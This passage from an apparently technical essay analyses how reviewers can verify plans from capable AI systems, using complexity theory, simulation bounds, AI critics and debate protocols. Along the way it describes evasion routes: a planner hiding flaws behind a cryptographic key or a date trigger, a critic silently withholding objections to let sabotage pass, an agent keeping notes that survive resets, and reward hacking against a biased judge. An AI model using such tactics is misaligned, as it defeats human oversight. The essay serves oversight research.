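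These results show that checking a conformant plan is often feasible even when there are far too many starts to try. They are weaker evidence about plans from a very capable system. Most of the benchmarks are puzzles about robots, packages and grids, and the planners that solved them weren't designed to hide flaws. A deceptive planner could make a flaw depend on a secret cryptographic key, as in Yao's construction. A solver would then probably run out of time, leaving the reviewer with neither a failing start nor a proof that there is none.

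### Adding up the failures

When the probabilities are known, the reviewer needs the plan's total probability of failure instead of a single starting state from which it fails. The formula for conformant plans still works, with an extra variable for each chance event, but the software has to add up the probabilities of the formula's solutions.

Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld (1994), in *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning*, give an example with a robot that has to pick up a block. Its gripper is dry with probability 0.7. A dry gripper succeeds 95% of the time and a wet one 50%. The one-step plan "pick up" fails in two ways:

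- The gripper is dry but slips, with probability 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035.
- The gripper is wet and slips, with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

The total is 0.185, so the plan succeeds with probability 0.815 and doesn't pass at θ = 0.9. Their planner therefore adds a step that dries a wet gripper 80% of the time. The gripper is then dry with probability 0.94, and the plan succeeds with probability 0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.923, so it passes.

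Programs called model counters avoid listing every failure by breaking the formula into parts. In "a and (b or c)", the part "a" shares no variables with "b or c", so the counter can find the probability of each part and multiply them. It can also rewrite "b or c" as "b, or (not-b and c)". These two cases can't both be true, so the counter can add their probabilities. If each variable is true with probability 1/2, the result is 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/4) = 0.375, the same as if it had listed all eight assignments.

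A formula that consists only of such products and sums is in a form called d-DNNF. Computing a probability from it takes time proportional to its length, but rewriting a formula in this form can make it exponentially longer. The hard part of evaluating a plan is then the rewriting.

Finding a plan requires a solver that handles both choices and chance, called an exist-random stochastic satisfiability solver. The E-MAJSAT problem of Littman and colleagues is the basic version of this task, and they suggested that good heuristics for it could help with many kinds of problems.

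Such a solver can't use all of a model counter's shortcuts. Suppose the planner chooses p, a coin toss decides b, and the plan succeeds if they match, so either choice succeeds with probability 1/2. A model counter can process p and b in whichever order makes the calculation shortest. But a solver that processes b first, and then picks the best p for each result, gets a probability of 1, as if the planner could choose after seeing the coin. To get the right answer, the solver has to process the choices before the chance events, and the formula may no longer split into convenient parts in that order.

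The wrong order still gives a useful upper limit. If a partly built plan would miss the threshold even at that limit, the solver can discard it and everything that builds on it. *A Counter-Example Based Approach to Probabilistic Conformant Planning* (Zhang, Grastien and Gretton, 2024) describes an earlier planner by Jinbo Huang that uses upper limits to discard partial plans.

Their own planner extends CPCES to plans that need only succeed with probability at least θ. Adding failing starts to the sample one at a time doesn't work here, because the goal may be unreachable from some of them. Once the sample includes such a start, no plan works for the whole sample, even though a plan could fail there and still meet the threshold. Their planner therefore rejects a plan only when it has found groups of failing starts with a combined probability above 1 − θ. The next plan has to work for at least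 one of the groups found for each rejected plan.

In their example, a robot has to reach the centre of a 3 × 3 grid with probability at least 0.75, and it can move sideways only in the top row. It starts in the left, middle and right columns with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The plan "do nothing" fails whenever the robot starts in the left or right column. This has probability 0.3, which exceeds the permitted 0.25, so the planner rejects the plan. The final plan, "up, left, right, down", fails from the right column and from the bottom row, each of which has probability 0.1. The cell they share has probability 0.01, so the plan fails with probability 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.19 and is accepted.

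Zhang and colleagues found that this method works particularly well when the threshold is high, perhaps because few starts can then be given up, which makes the problem resemble ordinary conformant planning. Each round consists of finding groups of failing starts, calculating their probability and finding a new plan, and Zhang and colleagues report that any of these steps can become the bottleneck. A reviewer with a finished plan can skip the third step and all the earlier rounds, but still has to calculate the probability of the failing starts.

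### Estimating the success rate by simulation

A simulator avoids this calculation. It picks a start and the result of each action at random, according to the model's probabilities, and records whether the plan reaches the goal. After many independent runs, the share of successes is close to the true probability. A result called the Hoeffding bound gives a sufficient number of runs N:

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

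Here ε is the largest acceptable error in the estimate, and δ is the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it. For ε = δ = 0.01, the bound is ln(200) / 0.0002, or about 26,500 runs. If a plan succeeds in 92% of these runs, the reviewer can estimate that its true probability of success is between 91% and 93%. Estimates made this way are wrong in at most one in a hundred tests.

Neither the number of facts nor the length of the plan appears in the formula. A plan with a trillion possible starts needs no more runs than one with a hundred, although each run may take longer.

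| Error ε | Chance of a larger error δ | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 265 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 26,500 |
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 72,500 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 2.6 million |

More confidence is cheap, but more precision is expensive, since each extra decimal place takes a hundred times as many runs.

This makes simulation a poor way to decide close cases. In the sand-castle example, the two best plans are both within 0.01 of the threshold θ = 0.57. The bound requires about 47,000 runs per plan to decide reliably which of them pass, while an exact calculation considers only 64 paths. With ten steps, two plans can differ by about one in a million. If the threshold lies halfway between them, the bound requires about 12 trillion runs, while an exact calculation considers about a million paths.

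### When close calls don't matter

Reviewers rarely need to decide such close cases. Someone who sets θ at 0.9 is unlikely to have a good reason to accept a plan at 0.9001 and reject one at 0.8999. Suppose a reviewer must accept plans that succeed with probability at least θ + ε, must reject those at θ − ε or below, and may decide either way in between. If one run of the model takes polynomial time and ε isn't extremely small, simulation solves this problem in polynomial time with a small chance of error.

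Problems that computers can solve in this way make up the class BPP. The corresponding class for finding plans is MA, in which every "yes" answer has a short proof (here, the plan) that passes a quick randomised check (here, simulation).

| Requirement | Checking | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Exact threshold | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| Either answer allowed near the threshold | In BPP | In MA |

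Strictly speaking, the second row needs versions of these classes that allow any answer in the grey area. Many theorists expect that randomness adds no real power in either case, so that BPP equals P and MA equals NP. Checking would then be easy and finding hard, as with full information. Finding stays hard either way, because the problem still includes ordinary planning, where every plan succeeds with probability 0 or 1.

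Simulation also removes the counting from the search for a plan. Suppose there are 10^10 possible plans. The planner can draw about 142,000 scenarios in advance, each of which fixes the starting state and the result of every chance event. With 99% probability, the share of scenarios in which a plan succeeds is within 0.01 of its true success probability for all 10^10 plans at once. The planner is left with an ordinary search for a plan that works in enough of these scenarios.

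If the reviewer requires an observed success rate of at least 0.91 in 26,500 runs, a plan whose true probability of success is below 0.9 has at most a 1% chance of passing. An honest planner can be nearly certain of passing by aiming for a true probability of 0.92 or more. This makes the check easy, but the reviewer will reject some plans that are only just good enough.

A dishonest planner may keep submitting bad plans until one passes by luck. If each of 100 bad plans has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. Lowering δ to one in a million reduces this to 0.01% and takes less than three times as many runs per plan. The planner may also know in advance which random numbers the simulator will use, and write a plan that works for those. The reviewer therefore has to draw new random numbers after receiving the plan.

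Simulation also has to be fast enough. The bound may require only 26,500 runs, but if the model is so detailed that each run takes an hour, a single computer would take three years to finish them.

### Failures that simulation misses

An error of 0.01 is far too large when a failure would be catastrophic. Suppose a reviewer wants to rule out a failure rate above one in a million. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in N runs is (1 − p)^N. For p = 10^-6, this falls to 5% after about 3 million runs, so the reviewer needs that many runs without a failure to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. If one run fails, the reviewer needs about 4.7 million runs in total. For a rate of one in a billion, the standard Yao expects society to demand of the most powerful systems, the reviewer needs about 3 billion runs without a failure.

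A fast simulator can manage this many runs, but the number needed doubles each time the failure becomes half as likely. If a plan fails from exactly one of 2^40 equally likely starts, 3 million runs have about a 1 in 370,000 chance of including that start. A 95% chance of finding it would take about 3.3 trillion runs.

If the starts really are equally likely, a flaw this rare may not matter. But the probabilities in a model are often guesses, and a dishonest planner may know more about the situation than the reviewer. Such a planner could choose a flaw that appears only on a particular date or after a particular message. In a simulation with random dates and messages, the flaw would seem to have a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing, even though the planner expects it to.

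A SAT solver can do much better here. If the plan fails only when 40 facts all have particular values, and the model encodes this directly, the solver can work backwards from the failure to find those values. How well the solver does depends on how complicated the conditions for failure are, not on how rare the failure is.

No method can quickly tell zero risk from a tiny risk in every case unless P equals NP. A plan can set a formula's n variables at random, as in the PP proof, and fail exactly when those values make the formula true. If the formula has no solution, the risk is zero. If it has one, the risk is at least 1 in 2^n, or about 10^-15 for 50 variables. Telling these two cases apart would decide whether the formula is satisfiable, so it is NP-hard. Estimating the risk to within a factor of two is also NP-hard, because such an estimate would be zero exactly when the risk is zero.

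Programs called approximate model counters make estimates of this kind by combining a solver with random numbers. They add random conditions, such as "an even number of these 20 facts are true", to the formula for "this plan fails". On average, each condition removes about half of the remaining solutions. If the solver keeps finding solutions until about 20 conditions have been added, the original formula probably had about 2^20 solutions. With 2^40 equally likely starts, that means a risk of about one in a million. This method can estimate even a tiny risk with a modest number of solver calls, where plain simulation would need millions or trillions of runs. But each call is itself a satisfiability problem, and the random conditions tend to make it harder.

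## Reviewing objections instead of whole plans

When a solver runs out of time, other AI systems can still look for flaws in the plan, and the reviewer can judge their objections instead of the whole plan. Google DeepMind intends to use this kind of AI help. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that a system gets harder to supervise as its capabilities increasingly exceed the overseer's, so people alone can't oversee sufficiently powerful systems.

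### Following a counterexample

An invalid conformant plan always has a counterexample that a single run can confirm, even though a valid plan may have no short proof. In the gate example, a critic might object that the battery could be flat. The reviewer checks that the model allows this and then follows the three-step plan, which fails at the first step because the generator won't start.

Suppose a plan has thirty steps and 60 unknown facts. An objection gives a value for each fact, and the reviewer can check it by following the thirty steps once. Checking the whole plan would take about 10^18 such runs. As with a starting state where a solver finds that the plan fails, the reviewer doesn't have to trust whoever found the objection, and a false one wastes only one run.

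Software can do these runs, but people have a reason to look at the objections that hold up. A reviewer who knows that someone charged the battery this morning will see that the objection comes from an overly pessimistic model rather than a bad plan. Another counterexample may reveal a danger the reviewer had never considered.

Objections to other kinds of work are harder to settle. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) describes AI systems that criticise scientific papers. With these systems, the bottleneck moves from producing criticisms to deciding which are justified. When the system was set to raise as many concerns as possible, 96.3% of those concerns still awaited a decision. The same would happen with objections to a plan, such as "the villagers will resent this", that concern things outside the model.

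### What silence is worth

If the critic finds no counterexample, the plan may be valid, or the critic may have missed a flaw. Suppose 200 of 1,000 plans are flawed, the critic finds a flaw in 90% of those, and the reviewer rejects every false objection. Then 800 valid plans and 20 flawed ones remain, so the probability that a remaining plan is flawed is 20/820, or about 2.4%. If the critic finds a flaw in only half of the flawed plans, the probability is 100/900, or about 11%.

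| Flawed before review | Critic finds 50% | Critic finds 90% | Critic finds 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 11% | 2.4% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 33% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

At a 2.4% risk per plan, someone who approves 100 plans has about a 92% chance of approving at least one that is flawed.

Actual detection rates depend heavily on how people set up the critic. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes an AI judge that looks for product defects in video advertisements. On a cautious setting, 71% of the judge's warnings would be correct, but it would catch only 15 of 29 defective scenes, which is close to the 50% column. The developers chose a setting that catches nearly all defects, although only about half its warnings are correct, because a reviewer can dismiss a false warning with one click. The same choice makes sense for conformant plans, where a false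 objection is also quick to dismiss.

Some flaws are easier to find than others. In *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), the AI reviewer missed 111 comments that human reviewers had made on draft papers, but only 6 concerned major problems. If an AI reviewer raises no objection, that may therefore be better evidence against serious flaws than against small ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which AI reviewers caught inserted errors six to seven times as often as missing items. The explanation resembles the one for coNP: a critic can only examine the candidates it thinks of, but certifying that nothing is missing requires examining all of them.

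Adding critics helps if they miss different flaws. If two independent critics each find half the flaws, together they find 75%, which lowers the probability in the 20% row from 11% to 5.9%. If they miss the same flaws, it stays at 11%. Real AI reviewers are somewhere in between. A study of Nature-family papers, cited in *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, found that AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped strongly.

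A lack of objections can also mislead the people who still look at the plan. In advertising project scenes reviewed by more than one person, 26 of the 29 product problems that the AI judge hadn't flagged were each noticed by only one reviewer, compared with 30 of the 260 that it had flagged. Perhaps people look less carefully where there is no warning, or the problems that the judge misses are also hard for people to see. Some AI critics even praise the flaw. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), one AI reviewer listed a reference to a non-existent folder as a strength of the file it was reviewing.

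### If the critic withholds objections

A dishonest critic can't get a valid conformant plan rejected, because its objections fail when the reviewer runs them. But the critic can let an invalid plan pass by saying nothing. Suppose that 190 of the 200 flawed plans contain honest mistakes and 10 contain sabotage, and that the critic reports 90% of the mistakes and none of the sabotage.

The critic has caught 171 of the 200 flawed plans, so 29 of the 829 plans without objections are flawed, or 3.5%. But the share of sabotaged plans has risen from 1% to 1.2%, because review removed other plans and none of the sabotaged ones. A critic's detection rate on ordinary mistakes therefore can't be used to predict how well it will detect sabotage. Christiano's standard in the exchange with Wentworth was a meaningful chance of catching fraud, which requires a critic that tries to catch it.

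Reviewers can plant flaws to test the critic, though this fails if the critic recognises the tests. They can also reward the critic for finding flaws and the planner for avoiding them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested a similar approach on mathematics problems. They trained one AI model both to write solutions and to criticise them, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. The critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

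Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%. But when critiques had no length limit, the critic soon won on almost every problem by writing more, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words.

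The critic in this experiment earned its reward by persuading the judge. A critic of conformant plans can instead earn its reward only when its counterexample makes the plan fail, so verbosity doesn't help it. The critic and the planner could still cooperate if both value the plan's success more than the reward.

### Why one bad outcome refutes nothing

A plan that only has to succeed with probability θ can pass even if many of its paths fail, as in the sand-castle example, so a critic who points to one failing path has shown very little about whether the plan passes.

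The planner can't always offer a short proof that the plan passes, either, unless NP equals coNP. When the starting states are equally likely and θ = 1, a plan passes exactly if it is conformant. If every passing plan had a short proof, every conformant plan would have one too, and NP would equal coNP because validating conformant plans is coNP-complete. Short proofs for every "yes" answer to problems in PP would also make NP equal coNP, since PP contains coNP.

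Short proofs that a plan misses its threshold would have the same consequence. The plan from the PP proof sets a formula's n variables at random and succeeds if the formula is true. If θ = 1/2^n, one solution is enough to reach the threshold, so the plan misses it exactly when the formula has no solution. Deciding whether a formula has no solution is another coNP-complete problem.

The 3-SAT algorithm that Anthropic published in October 2026 doesn't change this. It also counts a formula's solutions, and the record of its calculation would prove the count, but the length of that record still grows faster than any polynomial.

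Some failure probabilities are easy to add up, however. In the earlier example of a robot picking up a block, a wet gripper alone accounts for a failure probability of 0.15, so a critic who points this out shows that the one-step plan doesn't pass at θ = 0.9. Such an objection works if a few simple conditions account for enough of the failures. If the failures have many unrelated causes, the reviewer has to use simulation instead.

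### How a debate can settle a count

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person decides who is right. They proved that a judge who works in polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE this way if the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally.

The sand castle example shows how this works for a probability. The plan "dig, build, build" succeeds on 36 of 64 paths, so it doesn't meet the threshold θ = 0.6. Suppose the planner claims that 42 paths succeed.

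1. The judge asks the planner to split the total. Digging produces a moat on two of four branches. The planner claims that 11 of the 16 continuations succeed on each branch with a moat and 10 of 16 on each branch without one. The sum is right: 2 × 11 + 2 × 10 = 42.
2. The critic knows that the true number without a moat is 7, so it disputes the 10. Building now produces a castle on one of four branches, where all 4 continuations succeed. To reach 10, the planner has to claim 2 of 4 on each of the other three.
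3. The critic disputes one of these claims. Only a single build without a moat is left, and by the rules it succeeds on 1 of 4 branches. The planner has lost.

The judge has checked two sums and one rule. A false total always has at least one false part, so the critic always has something to dispute. If the planner's total is true, all its parts can be true, and then the critic has no false part to dispute. With thirty steps, the debate takes about thirty rounds, although the plan has about 10^18 paths.

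Debates about all four planning problems have this form:

| Question | Class | What the debaters do |
|---|---|---|
| Is this plan conformant? | coNP | The critic names a starting state |
| Is there a conformant plan? | Σ2P | The planner names a plan, and the critic names a starting state |
| Does this plan reach θ? | PP | They narrow down a count |
| Is there a plan that reaches θ? | NP^PP | The planner names a plan, and they narrow down a count |

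Finding a plan rather than checking one adds one move to the debate but hardly any work for the judge, so the remaining difference in difficulty no longer matters to the judge. In general, debates with a fixed number of moves correspond to levels of the polynomial hierarchy, and debates whose number of moves grows polynomially correspond to PSPACE (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*). Debate can therefore also settle questions about plans with loops, but not every question about knowledge-based programs with loops, because those questions are EXPSPACE-complete.

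The critic still has to solve the problem that made validation hard, which is calculating the true count. Without that count, it couldn't have known which claim to dispute. Lechner and colleagues point out that the existence of a winning strategy doesn't mean a debater can find it. They also doubt that any physical computer, however advanced, will solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones.

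### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked in *Debate is efficient with your time* how many bits of a debate the judge must read. In their method, one debater writes out every step of a calculation and the other points to a wrong step. The judge reads only that step's location, result and two inputs. For a calculation with s elementary steps, this takes log2(s) + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for about a million steps and 43 for about a trillion.

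The judge can review a disputed counterexample in much the same way. A run of a thirty-step plan over 40 facts is a table with 1,240 entries. If the planner claims that the plan reaches the goal from the critic's starting state, it has to fill in the table. The critic needs 11 bits to point to an entry that doesn't follow from the row above, and the judge then checks that entry and the few it depends on.

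They also prove that the questions a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger version of PSPACE. For a million-bit input, they put this number at around 20. That is close to the minimum for any question whose answer depends on the whole input, and harder questions can take several times as many. The result limits only how much the judge reads, so the debaters' text can still be as long as the entire calculation. They leave open whether debates between real language models behave this way.

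The theory also assumes a judge who never makes mistakes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested non-experts on little-known scientific and technological developments. The participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement, accuracy didn't improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

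This is a real gain, but the judges were still wrong more than two times in five, and guessing would be right half the time. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. A debate about a plan can end with the judge looking up a rule, which should be much harder to get wrong than deciding who was more convincing, as the judges did in these debates.

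The judge's mistakes matter more when developers use the verdicts to train the debaters. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which AI systems that learn from a perfect judge make d mistakes before they get everything right. If the judge errs k times, the systems make at least about d × k mistakes.

### Flaws that nobody can find

A dishonest debater can win by proposing a plan with a flaw that neither side can find. Suppose the unknown facts encode a number, and the plan fails exactly when that number is a factor of a given N other than 1 and N. If N is the product of two large primes, a fast test can show that N isn't prime. Both debaters can therefore know that the plan has a counterexample, but as far as anyone knows, no ordinary computer can find it in a reasonable time.

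The planner divides the possible numbers into intervals and claims that none of the intervals contains a factor. The critic knows that this is false but doesn't know which interval to dispute. If it guesses wrong, the debate continues on a true claim and the planner wins. In this example the reviewer could run the primality test too, but other problems may have no such shortcut. Beth Barnes described this kind of failure as the obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments.

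Prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025, reduces the problem by changing the critic's task. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the critic estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of picking one to dispute. The planner then chooses a claim and says whether the critic's estimate is too high or too low. If one of four claims is false and nobody can tell which, the critic gives each a 75% chance of being true. The planner can't reliably show that any of these estimates is wrong, so it gets little reward.

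They prove that an honest critic can, on average, do as well as the planner with comparable computing power. "Comparable" here includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims per round. That factor is about 16,000 for four claims and 10 billion for ten, so each round can contain only a few claims.

An honest planner with a true conclusion is sure to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the individual claims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion of a stable argument can be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its claims. The paper's original version defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and a corrected version appeared in July 2026.

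*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method for the same arguments. Suppose a conclusion holds if most of 99 research papers support it, and a debater claims that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. Checking one of the 66 at random then exposes a false claim about a quarter of the time (ρ is about 4). If the debater claims only 50 supporting papers, a single error could overturn the conclusion, and the critic can win by objecting that the argument is too sensitive.

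Suppose a claim about a paper rests on 99 others, each of those rests on 99 more, and so on for three levels. The bottom level then has about 970,000 claims. One random path down through the levels finds an error with probability at least about 1 in 64, so around 300 paths give a 99% chance of finding one. The number of paths needed grows exponentially with the number of levels d, roughly as ρ^d. The method works for each individual question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

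Both methods work poorly for conformant plans. The claim "the plan works from every starting state" splits into "it works whenever x is true" and "it works whenever x is false", where x is one of the unknown facts. Both claims must be true, so ρ is 2 in each round. With 60 unknown facts, there are 60 rounds. ρ^d is then 2^60, or about 10^18, so the critic saves no work compared with running the plan from every starting state.

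Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do better if it treats the human judge as a black box that only answers questions. This bound applies when a person has to judge the outcomes. A planning model, by contrast, has rules that anyone can read, and a solver may find a shortcut in them.

### Checking one system without an opponent

Debate also assumes that one of the two systems is honest and as capable as the other. If the model is fully specified, the reviewer doesn't need that assumption. A theorem from the early 1990s, IP = PSPACE, implies that one untrusted system can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true claim in PSPACE by answering random questions, and has almost no chance of convincing it of a false one. A planner could use this method to prove that its plan reaches θ, even if no short written proof exists. But the planner would have to do the counting, and only software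 could follow the exchange.

The theorem doesn't apply to calculations that consult people, for example about whether an outcome is acceptable. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) avoids this limit for robust calculations, whose result stays the same even if a small share ε of the answers is wrong. A false result therefore means that more than a share ε of the answers are false. With ε = 1%, checking 300 random answers finds a false one about 95% of the time. The method can't work without robustness, because a single false answer could change the result and the verifier would have to check them all.

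*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce the work this takes by treating the AI system as a program that the reviewer can reset. After each question, the reviewer restores the system to an earlier state, so its answers can't depend on the other questions. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the verifier consulted the judge, a simple image classifier, about 76 times, compared with up to 67 million times for the full calculation. The guarantee fails if the system can keep notes somewhere that the reviewer doesn't reset, which would be a serious concern for agents with access to files or the internet.

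| Protocol | Needs an honest AI system | Cost to the honest side | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (2018) | Yes | Unlimited | None |
| Prover-estimator debate | Yes | Comparable to the opponent's | Stable argument |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | About ρ^d paths | ρ is small |
| Chen and colleagues | No | Polynomial in the original calculation | Robust calculation |
| Guan and colleagues | No | Proportional to the original calculation | Robust calculation, full reset |

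The last two rows give the amount of work relative to the original calculation, which may itself take 10^18 runs for a plan with 60 unknown facts. These protocols can therefore let a reviewer use the planner's check, but they can't help if nobody can do the check. In Guan and colleagues' protocol, the reviewer's software also needs a preparation step that takes about as long as the calculation itself, so the step is worthwhile only if many plans go through the same calculation.

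Robustness also rules out the strictest requirements. If a person must find the outcome acceptable from every starting state, one false answer changes the verdict. If only 90% of the outcomes must be acceptable and 99% are, 9% of the answers would have to change to reverse the verdict, and about 32 random checks would expose a false claim with 95% probability.

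## Accepting only plans that are easy to check

A reviewer can also avoid hard checks by sending back every plan that a quick check can't show to be valid. The reviewer then no longer has to decide, for every possible plan, whether it works. A returned plan may be good, but the planner has to find another or justify it better, much as Christiano's customer can ask for a taller pile of sand.

The policy needs a sound but incomplete check, meaning one that never passes an invalid plan but rejects some valid ones. For example, the reviewer could run a SAT solver for up to ten minutes and approve a plan only if the solver proves in that time that no possible starting state makes the plan fail. A dishonest planner gains nothing by resubmitting bad plans to this check, whereas a simulator may eventually pass one by luck. Hiding a flaw behind a cryptographic key doesn't help either, because the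 solver would run out of time and the reviewer would send the plan back.

### Keeping track of what is known

Son and Baral (2001), in *Formalizing sensing actions*, describe a much faster check, the 0-approximation. It goes through the plan once and records each fact as true, false or unknown, so it never has to list the possible starting states. For each action, the checker follows four rules:

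1. If any precondition isn't known to be true, reject the plan.
2. If the condition for an effect is known to be true, record the effect.
3. If the condition for an effect is unknown, the effect may or may not happen. If it would change a known fact, record that fact as unknown.
4. Leave all other facts as they were.

The plan passes if every fact in the goal is known to be true at the end. Let K be the known facts before an action, D the effects that definitely happen, P all the effects that may happen, and ¬P the opposites of those effects. The known facts after the action are D ∪ (K \ ¬P).

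Son and Baral illustrate the third rule with a bomb that has a lock. Trying to disarm the bomb works if the lock is on but sets off an explosion if the lock is off. At the start, the bomb is neither disarmed nor exploded, and nobody knows the position of the lock. After the action "disarm", the checker has to record both "disarmed" and "exploded" as unknown. If it ignored effects with unknown conditions, it would still record the bomb as not exploded, and could accept a plan that sets it off.

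The work per step is at most proportional to the number of known facts times the size of the domain description. With 40 facts and 100 rules, a thirty-step plan takes about 120,000 comparisons, even with a trillion possible starting states. The check is sound because it keeps a fact only if that fact holds from every possible starting state.

### Why finding a plan becomes easier too

The planner now has to answer a different question:

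is there a π that passes the quick check?

A computer can guess a plan and check it in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. It is NP-complete because it includes ordinary planning as a special case, where nothing is unknown and the 0-approximation is exact.

| Requirement for a plan of polynomial length | Checking | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| It is conformant | coNP-complete | Σ2P-complete |
| It passes the 0-approximation | In P | NP-complete |

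Baral, Kreinovich and Trejo, who had proved the Σ2P result, also showed that the 0-approximation lowers the complexity to NP under certain conditions. Son and Tu (2006) explain in *On the Completeness of Approximation Based Reasoning and Planning in Action Theories* that this reduction depends on describing the start by a single list of known facts. Such a list can't include "either/or" information. In *Conformant Planning for Domains with Constraints*, Son, Tu and colleagues turn the two statements "f or g" and "p or q" into four separate lists and check the plan against each. Each added statement of this kind can double the number of lists, so thirty could produce about a billion.

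*Complexity and Approximation Studies of Finding Polynomially Bounded Length Plans* (2003) reports that approximate planning also lowers the complexity for goals about the whole course of a plan, such as keeping a village dry throughout, and not just for goals about the final state.

Under this policy, plans are therefore easy to check and hard to find, the same combination that makes review attractive when information is complete. The policy achieves this by changing what the planner has to look for. Deciding whether an arbitrary plan is conformant is as hard as before.

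A similar policy can work for plans that only need to succeed with probability θ. The planner names a set of circumstances, and the reviewer runs a quick check to confirm that the plan works whenever they hold. Suppose the check confirms that a plan works whenever the battery is charged and the gate isn't jammed. If these conditions are independent and have probabilities 0.97 and 0.96, the plan succeeds with probability at least 0.93, so the reviewer can accept it at θ = 0.9 without examining any other case.

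This check also rejects some good plans. The sand-castle plan "build, build, build" succeeds with probability 0.578 because any of the three attempts may work. To guarantee success, the planner would have to name a particular attempt that works, and each attempt works with probability only 0.25.

### A valid plan that fails the check

Suppose action A reaches the goal if x is true, action B reaches it if x is false, and nobody knows whether x is true. The plan "A, B" is valid, but it fails the 0-approximation:

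| | If x is true | If x is false | What the checker records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Goal not reached | Goal not reached | Goal false |
| After A | Goal reached | Goal not reached | Goal unknown |
| After B | Goal reached | Goal reached | Goal unknown |

After the first action, a person could note that the goal is reached unless x is false. The checker can't record this, because it stores each fact separately. At B, the condition "x is false" is still unknown, so the checker can't record that B reaches the goal either.

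For the same reason, the 0-approximation rejects all plans that the coNP-hardness proof builds from formulas. Each action in those plans achieves the goal only if the unknown facts meet certain conditions, so the goal never becomes known. The check is fast because it rejects these plans without determining which of them are valid.

The reviewer can show that the plan in the example is valid by running the check twice, once with x true and once with x false. The plan passes both times, and one of the two cases must hold. Splitting on k facts takes 2^k runs, so with 60 unknown facts the reviewer can't split on all of them, and it matters which ones they choose.

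Son and Tu give a polynomial-time method for choosing which unknown facts to split on. It selects a fact if some part of the goal, or whether some action is possible, depends both on that fact being true and on it being false. They prove that after splitting on all the selected facts, the check accepts every valid plan. If the method selects five of the 60 facts, 32 runs are enough, but if it selects all 60, the reviewer again needs about 10^18. The method may select more facts than necessary.

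*Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* describes another way to reason by cases. It adds facts such as "the goal is reached if x was true at the start" to the planning problem. If the goal is reached whether x was true or false at the start, a "merge" step records that it is reached. An ordinary planning program can then search for a plan, and the merge steps are removed from the result.

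The number of added facts grows exponentially with the problem's "conformant width", roughly the number of separate uncertainties that must be combined to establish one goal or precondition. Most benchmark problems have a small, fixed width, so this method finds all their valid plans while adding only a polynomial number of facts. A planner based on it performed best in the conformant track of the 2006 International Planning Competition.

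A check can take much more work and still be incomplete. Son and Baral also define a 1-approximation, which considers all possible values of the unknown facts at every step but keeps only the facts that hold in all cases. With 30 unknown facts, a single step takes about a billion times as much work. This check accepts an action that reaches the goal in one way if x is true and in another if x is false. But suppose one action makes p true if x is true and q true if x is false, and the next action reaches the goal if p or q is true. After the first action, neither p nor q is known by itself, so the 1-approximation rejects this valid plan.

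### Why every quick check rejects some valid plans

Checking whether a conformant plan is valid is coNP-complete, so no polynomial-time check can be both sound and complete unless P equals NP. Short proofs from the planner would let the reviewer accept more plans, but probably not all the valid ones.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that any fixed, sound verifier, even one with unlimited computing power, must leave some compliant cases uncertified once they are complex enough. A case consists of an input, an AI system's output and a policy that the output must satisfy. Its complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

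The theorem behind this conclusion is about a longer statement, "this case complies and its complexity is greater than n". If a verifier could prove this for some case with a very large n, a short program could search through all proofs, find the first one for that n and print its case. The case would then have a short description, which contradicts the proof.

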